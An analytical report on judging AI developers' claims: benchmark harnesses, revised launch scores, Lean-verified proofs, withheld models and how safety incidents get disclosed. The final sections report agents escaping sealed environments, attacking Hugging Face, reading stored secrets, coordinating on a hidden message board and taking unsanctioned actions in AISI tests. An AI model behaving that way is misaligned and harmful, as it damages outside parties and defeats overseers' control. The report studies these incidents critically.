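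About two weeks later, Google released to subscribers a faster version of Deep Think, the model that had taken part in the Olympiad. Google made clear to customers that this version was weaker by reporting that, in its own tests, it performed at bronze level on the same problems.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's Astra on ARC-AGI-3, each from a different harness. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses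 long conversations instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). That is the highest of the six results in the right-hand column, which average 98.3%. Reporting the best effort level instead of the average therefore raised the score by less than 2 points, while the choice of harness raised it by about 37.

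OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard harness makes models look worse than they are. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, and outside developers can switch them on. Customers who want to know what Astra can do therefore have good reason to look at its higher score. This was not true of o3, because nobody could buy the version that had scored 87.5%.

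Astra's 99.9% is a poor basis for comparing models unless the others also get favourable conditions. Many reports set it beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% under conditions comparable to Sol's, which is still a very large improvement.

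OpenAI also changed several figures around the launch. Forlini compared a draft the company sent to journalists with archived copies of the published announcement. The draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the result at high effort, which was better. Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and then up to 83%, and a lower score for a rival makes Astra's lead look larger.

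OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the corrections to give its best estimates. Some corrections favoured competitors. Two of Anthropic's models gained points on a medical test, and OpenAI doubled the score of its own older model on a hacking test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores changed so close to a launch, but he wanted developers to say what had changed whenever they revise a score.

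Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that higher scores help their marketing. The announcement carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." This is a written rule for which scores are disclosed, and readers can expect somewhat lower scores at any one setting. The disclaimer doesn't include the number of runs OpenAI made at each setting.

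### Announced scores and later ones

Few scores announced before a release have a later counterpart on the same benchmark. The table lists the pairs for the models above, along with o3's scores on AIME 2024 (a US school mathematics contest) and GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI graded itself both times. Willison recorded the preview scores during the livestream, and OpenAI gave the later ones at the release. The o3-mini row compares the developer's score with an independent tester's, since that model was already public.

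| Model and test | Announced | Later or independent | Share that remained | Known or likely differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1, 6 samples | 75.7% | 53% | 70% | Model, computing power, training data |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 53% | 61% | The same, with a larger gap in computing power |
| o3, FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% | 40% | Model, computing power, harness, problems |
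| o3, AIME 2024 | 96.7% | 91.6% | 95% | Model, possibly settings |
| o3, GPQA Diamond | 87.7% | 83.3% | 95% | Model, possibly settings |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | 34% | Computing power, harness, problems |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | 35 of 42 points | bronze level (19 to 27 points) | 54–77% | Faster version, grader |

The table suggests subtracting a few points from an announced score on a familiar test run under ordinary conditions. If the announced score is a record on a hard test, achieved with a large or unknown amount of computing power, it would not be surprising if the released model scored only half as high.

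These figures are very rough because five of the seven rows describe a single model and all the models come from two companies. The shares also make drops from scores near 100% look small. On AIME, o3 kept 95% of its score, but its error rate rose from 3.3% to 8.4%.

The table is itself a selected sample, because people investigate and write about scores mainly when they seem wrong. Few journalists report that a released model performed just as its developer promised. Some early scores also turn out to be too low, as the first hacking results for Mythos Preview did, and a reader who had adjusted those downward would have been even further off.

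Readers who expect the released product to perform worse than the announced score suggests shouldn't also lower their estimate of what the developer can do internally. OpenAI could run o3 with 1,024 samples per puzzle whenever it judged the answer worth the cost, even though its customers could not.

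## Proofs and software flaws that outsiders can check

Unlike a benchmark score, which a lucky run can raise, a proof's correctness does not depend on luck. But even after outsiders have confirmed a proof, how much it shows about the model's ability depends on the number of attempts and on the developer's choices about which problems to attempt, how much help to give and when to publish.

### The Riemann hypothesis

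On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note on his website that he believed he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the positions of the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones.

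If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the primes can't be spread very irregularly. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and it is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). A proof would guarantee that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, even for limits too large for a computer to check.

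Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the files and no explanatory comments. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologized for a joke about that figure. Outsiders could check the result, but they couldn't run the model he had worked with, an internal version of Claude.

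### What the Lean community checked

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through them. Because Buzzard wrote the questions before anyone outside Anthropic saw this proof, nobody could have chosen them to suit it.

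The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how:

- **Is the statement right?** Alpöge used a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had vetted.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output file.
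- **Does it prove that statement?** Someone could label a trivial theorem "Riemann hypothesis", or quietly redefine the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
- **Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** Volunteers exported the bare proof, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere, and ran several proof checkers on it.

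Different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Maier describes a further test of the definition, in which volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably not have led to Robin's inequality.

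On November 21 the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Maier said some of the slowest checks were still running the next morning, but none had rejected it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who documented the checks, put the chance that anything was fishy at approximately zero.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's files also contain a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, and Maier reports that these theorems passed the same comparison. Mathematicians often use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for broader families that the proof doesn't cover. Alpöge expects to prove a further extension with more time.

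The checkers don't explain why the theorem is true either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Terence Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing mathematically from this proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute still hadn't decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution, because it had written its rules before AI was used this way.

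### What the proof shows about Claude

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who had the ideas. By Alpöge's account, he chose the general approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and Claude then worked out the crucial steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He was praising his employer's product, which may be a reason to doubt his account. But he also admitted that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument, and that admission is probably true because it exposed him to criticism from colleagues like Conrad.

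The note includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from October 6 to November 16. Anthropic had already announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the question of how many of the zeros lie on the line, according to Freedom Bunker. In October, Tao guessed that AI companies were probably trying whatever they had on the hypothesis. Outsiders don't know how many of those attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one took.

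These unknowns matter for predicting what a customer could do with the same model. A customer who isn't an expert in number theory might make no progress, and even Alpöge might fail on the next problem of this difficulty. But the unknowns hardly weaken the inference that a system inside Anthropic could do much of the work on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, because a weak system wouldn't have produced a proof even in a thousand attempts.

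### "A constraint to respect"

Alpöge told readers more about the timing than a company usually would. He finished late on Sunday, November 15, and then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result, according to an AP account in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares on Wednesday, they began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge published on Friday.

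He called the timing "horrible" and wrote that "there was a constraint to respect". He added that the obvious cynical view of the timing was false. The Hindustan Times noted that he didn't say what the constraint was. The German news site inSüdthüringen, in *Einen Tag nach Börsengang*, took him to mean that he had waited so as not to affect the company's valuation. Rules on publicity around a share sale would be one reason to wait.

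The dates count against the cynical view that Anthropic used the proof to sell its shares for more, because a company with that aim would have wanted the news out before Wednesday. A second cynical view, that it wanted to support the price afterwards, fits the dates better, since the shares were falling towards the offer price on Friday morning. But a company trying to impress investors would hardly have relied on a file on an employee's personal website, without even a social media post. Alpöge also took responsibility for the date, writing that he couldn't bear to wait longer.

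His explanation is therefore plausible, but it also means Anthropic's leaders knew for several days about a historic result by an internal model while investors and everyone else did not. Outsiders learned of the delay only because he mentioned it. They can't tell from a correct proof how long the developer has had it, and a developer whose mathematician was less eager to publish could have waited for months.

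### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Two months earlier, on September 8, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that finding the solution took about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

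This proof passed formal checks too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that community members had run it through checkers they had built. But mathematicians still debate whether it answers the original question, according to the introduction to the interview, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

OpenAI's result is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Clay Institute's official description allows a breakdown under a suitably smooth force as an answer, but it also includes a version without any force, which is probably the one most people have in mind. Lean can't be used to determine which version matters, because it checks a proof against whatever statement the author supplies.

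Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on closely related equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denied, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). They also alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing power to find the solution.

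If the accusation about their ideas is true, the theorem still holds but is weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided. The accusers aren't neutral, since one of them works for OpenAI's main competitor. To judge the accusation, outsiders would need the model's prompts and working notes, which the finished proof doesn't contain.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Later in September, OpenAI said that its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't list them, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. On October 6, OpenAI made much of the claim checkable by publishing 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

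Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection of manuscripts had a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unformalized results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credited outside experts with spotting the error.

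Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that people had found, and few people had read much. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

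Selection makes such errors more common. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300, and produces a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If 2% of the wrong proofs get past the company's staff, the company will publish 300 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones. About 20% of its published results will be wrong, even though its staff catch 98% of the mistakes. A formal check removes nearly all of the 74. A large number of attempts is therefore a good reason to doubt a result that hasn't passed in Lean, but it matters little for one that has.

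Formal checks can also fail if people skip some of Buzzard's questions. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, some of OpenAI's Lean proofs had recently been found to have faults in the statement or the assumptions. Such a proof can be logically flawless and still prove the wrong theorem. The label "verified in Lean" is therefore weaker evidence than volunteers' examination of Alpöge's files.

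### The problems that OpenAI's model didn't solve

The example's figure of 4,000 is close to the real one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI disclosed it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. If each family of results answers one problem, OpenAI published a full or partial answer to about 9% of the problems. Counting only the families whose main result has a Lean proof gives about 4%.

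Few developers disclose this much about their failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well, since "thousands" could refer to minor puzzles or to the hardest questions in mathematics. Specialists could then see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve and test later models on the same problems.

The list might also show whether the model posed some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected it had, because some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. A model that invents some of its own problems may favour ones it can solve. Its success rate would then be a poor guide to how it would do on problems that mathematicians bring to it.

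According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said it had produced most of the results by one fixed procedure that used a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If OpenAI's account is accurate, hidden human help can't explain most of the collection. But OpenAI withheld the prompts and the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the procedure.

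The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that two of the most striking results were exceptions to the standard procedure. One was a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The other showed that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who combined those results with the three-hour figure would have overestimated what the standard procedure can do. Mowshowitz traces the first entry in Alpöge's timeline to an announcement OpenAI made that same day, so OpenAI's openness may have helped its rival get the more important result.

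An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and avoid using them for marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not name the model, but it gave estimates of the computing power and the number of problems, along with abridged reasoning for ten families of results.

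### Two out of 68, or five

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set shows how much more readers can learn when someone other than the developer sets the number of problems against which successes are counted. The set consists of 68 of the hundreds of open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of them on a fixed budget, and five when Epoch counted all attempts.

The fixed-budget result suggests that AI has about a 3% chance of solving another problem of the same kind on the same budget. The chance rises to about 7% if one counts everything that people tried, which presumably took more money or more patience. The headline "AI solves five open Erdős problems" would be true, but a reader might take it to mean that AI can now solve such problems easily.

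The first number is useful to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for a single attempt, and the second to someone worried about what a rich developer could achieve. The 63 failures are also informative, because Epoch can give the same problems to the next model.

OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, and outsiders don't know how hard the unsolved ones were. Its 9% therefore doesn't show that its model is better than those that attempted the Erdős set.

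### A problem named in advance

When a developer chooses the problems, critics can always suspect that it picked ones that happen to suit AI. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems and AI has a 2% chance of solving each of them this year. The chance that it solves at least one is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

People would then almost certainly hear that AI had solved *a* famous problem, but they would learn little from this about how it would do on the others. If they had instead named one of the problems beforehand as the test, AI would have only a 2% chance of passing, so a success would be strong evidence that the 2% was too low.

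Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made this argument after Alpöge's announcement. He wrote that people could previously ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems turned out to be easier for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. The record partly supports him. In a December 2024 post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. That same week, someone bet $200 on a proof by the end of 2026.

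People have named other problems too, so developers have some room to pick among them. If there were ten such tests and AI had a 2% chance of passing each, it would pass at least one 18% of the time, which is still far less than 87%. Navier–Stokes was also on a list that the Clay Institute drew up in 2000, which limits a developer's choice of problem, but the dispute over the outside force shows that the developer may still be able to choose which version to solve.

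Forecasts also suggest that no one had arranged the test to suit AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the announcement. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05%. Its answer did not account for another selection effect, which is that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

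In July, a user called Myk posted a humorous story in which the hypothesis was settled on November 21, 2026, the actual day of the certification. So many people post predictions about AI that a match like this isn't surprising, and nobody had singled out Myk as a good forecaster beforehand.

### GPT-2 and the text that OpenAI held back

Outsiders can only partly check whether a model has a dangerous ability, because a full demonstration could do harm. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version and samples from the full one.

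OpenAI stated how many tries each of its showcase samples from GPT-2 had taken. A news story about English-speaking unicorns took ten, and a rant against recycling took 25. OpenAI also estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. Readers who noticed these numbers could judge GPT-2's ordinary performance better than viewers of Sora's first clips could judge Sora's five years later.

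OpenAI's claim about GPT-2's ability turned out to be right, though critics had accused the company of stoking fear for publicity. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and anyone could then see that it wrote as the samples suggested.

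OpenAI's warning was harder to judge. In November, the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which counts against the most alarming version of the warning. But people who generate spam don't disclose their methods, and the delay had given researchers nine months to work on detecting machine-written text. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

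### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar decision on April 7, 2026, on the grounds that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One example had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Outsiders could confirm such examples because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. But more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing their details would have helped attackers, so outsiders couldn't confirm most of them.

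For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This stops a company from passing off later discoveries as old ones. Readers can also count the hashes that Anthropic never explains.

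Anthropic also reported how many runs it had made on OpenBSD. About a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, turned up the flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The total is therefore a better estimate of what it would cost to find such a flaw.

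The evidence for the thousands of claimed flaws was weaker. Expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and given the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them. Anthropic was sending the most serious-looking reports to reviewers first, so readers couldn't assume that the rest were as accurate.

### LeCun, Marcus and other critics

Yann LeCun dismissed the alarm about Mythos as "BS from self-delusion." He had criticized predictions of dangerous AI for years, so his remark was predictable and added little evidence.

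Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, gave reasons that others could examine, pointing out that some of the Firefox browser's usual protections were switched off when Anthropic tested attacks on it. Anthropic had disclosed this, but much of the coverage had not made it clear. The result therefore showed that the model could complete a difficult part of an attack, but not that it could break into an ordinary user's computer through Firefox.

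Marcus also argued that Mythos was roughly on trend in an index of general ability. This is weaker evidence, because a model can be on trend overall and still be far ahead at one task.

His third reason came from AISLE, a security company that had given small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Many of the models spotted the problem, and AISLE concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant passages, which made the task much easier, and the same models might miss the flaws when searching a full codebase. AISLE also sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had a commercial interest in its conclusion, just as Anthropic had in the opposite one.

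### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement. The hardest of its tests that any model could finish at the time was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done. AISI warned that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

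AISI reported all ten runs, including the failures. With only ten runs, however, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference alone could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version had never completed that one. Together, the two results make real improvement the better explanation.

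AISI chose the test and counted the successes itself, so Anthropic's motives had little influence on the institute's main finding. Anyone who discounted Anthropic's claims in April because the company was about to sell shares would have been wrong about that finding. Anthropic still decided which version AISI could test, and when.

### What wider access showed

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported in April that the browser's new version fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla had worked closely with Anthropic, but anyone can inspect Firefox's code and see that the fixes exist. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen, so the model's advantage was finding so many so quickly.

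Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and sent curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, a report that listed five security flaws as confirmed. His team accepted one of them, with low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been primarily marketing, though he thought AI tools in general were far better at finding security flaws than traditional tools.

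Stenberg's result and Mozilla's are compatible because other AI tools had already examined curl and its developers had fixed the problems those tools found, leaving less to discover. Readers would expect too much of the model on well-tested software if they knew only Mozilla's result, and too little on other software if they knew only Stenberg's.

In May, Anthropic published a larger sample from its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62%. The model had exaggerated the severity of flaws more often than in the 198 reports reviewed in April. Even so, the reviewers confirmed about 1,100 serious flaws, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's dismissal.

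Whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model depends on how many of these flaws attackers would have found and used if they had gotten it in April. The reviews don't settle this, and no one could find out because Anthropic withheld the model.

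## Safety problems in internal models

Developers readily announce the flaws their models find in other people's software, but they have less to gain from disclosing that a model cheated on a test or broke into a stranger's server. If that happens inside the company, outsiders have no evidence to check and often no reason to ask about it.

### How bad news gets lost

Disclosure of a safety problem can fail at several points. The developer may never run the test that would reveal the problem. Staff may notice it but not write it down, or record it only in an internal document. The company may publish it months late, or publish it promptly but make it sound minor.

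Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* sorts these practices into four types. A company can influence which research people do and how they do it (information generation), control who sees the results (visibility), influence how much others trust those results (perceived credibility), or avoid recognizing a risk (acknowledgment). Skipping a test affects generation, publishing late affects visibility, and soft wording affects credibility or acknowledgment.

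Ezell and Bucknall based their scheme on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, so it suggests where AI developers could lose or hide bad news but does not show how often they do. The evidence on frequency is uneven.

Skipped and narrowed tests are the best-documented problems because developers describe their own testing. OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, showed that the company had tested earlier versions of the model for dangerous abilities, but not the version it released. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the tested versions were nearly final and that the later changes were minor, according to Antena 3's *Profitul devine mai important decât siguranța pentru companiile din domeniul AI*, a Romanian account of a CNBC investigation. He may well have been right, but only a test of the final version could have confirmed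 it.

A developer can also limit what outside investigators look at. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13 in the attack on Hugging Face. That period leaves out May and June, when OpenAI's staff missed warning signs. Readers learned about those signs from OpenAI's own report.

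Problems that staff saw but never wrote down would leave almost no direct evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents after the Hugging Face attack. Such a request can only preserve what someone has written, and staff may write fewer notes if they expect lawyers to read them.

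Staff can also record a problem without treating it as serious. In late May, an internal OpenAI team watched an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same board and decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. This evidence is strong because OpenAI published it against its own interest, but it suggests bad judgement more than concealment.

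It is harder to show that OpenAI softened its account of the attack. OpenAI staff had shown a security conference real messages that the agents left for one another, but Forlini found that the company's 37-page report contained only a hypothetical one. The report also had no code and omitted the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents, whereas Hugging Face's shorter account included lines of code and evidence from its systems. But OpenAI also admitted in the report that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack, and that agents had read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems. OpenAI would probably have left out these admissions if it had been determined to soften the story.

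### Research that stays inside

Developers keep some safety research to themselves, but outsiders don't know how much of it is bad news. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects accounts from current and former staff. Its author is confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and calls parts of the argument speculative.

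Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work is unpublished and that its safety staff concentrated on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right if most of the unpublished work concerns practical risks. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao conceded that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

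An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is common, the published research will make safety look closer to solved than it is, even if every paper is accurate.

For Google DeepMind, the post relies on an April 2025 Financial Times report that described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rivals. At Anthropic, a senior employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though not everything was published. Another Anthropic researcher later said much the same and mentioned the effort that publishing takes.

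This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people whom the author could reach or find online, and none of them described a particular dangerous finding that a company had suppressed. The author uses the term *safety hoarding* for withholding important safety research for commercial gain, but thinks that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some results, such as a working method for bypassing a released model's safeguards, which would help people misuse the model.

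Some of the withheld research would be good news about safety. If a company has a technique that stops its models from cheating and keeps it secret so that rivals can't copy it, outsiders will think the company's models are less safe than they are. The post cites interviews with people at self-driving car companies, who were reluctant to share crash data because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

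### Who spoke first in 2026

Incidents that affected someone outside the company are easier to date than unpublished research. The table gives the main cases of summer 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who told the public first | Unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | Yes, along with GPT-5.6 Sol |
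| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 23 | Australia's prime minister | Yes |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | April to July | Late July | July 30 | Anthropic | At least one |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in outside tests | July | By August 4 | August 4 | The testers | Yes, Mythos 5 |
| Meta's models and real-world systems | — | — | By August 26 | Meta | Probably |

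The dates for Anthropic's incidents are the least certain of those given because they come from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Axios reported Meta's admission in one sentence without dates, adding only that the hacking happened in testing before deployment. The table is incomplete, since Axios wrote in August that every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents.

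Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had obtained any of OpenAI's data. Forlini reports that an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the evidence against its own agents. OpenAI claimed responsibility two days later.

In the review that followed, Anthropic searched for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from environments that, in the company's words, "should have been sealed off" (Tech.co, *AI Models Are Breaking Free*). It disclosed three undetected breaches on July 30, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

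The outside tests became public through the testers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK's AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two models. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Neither developer could have kept these results secret for long, because AISI had its own records.

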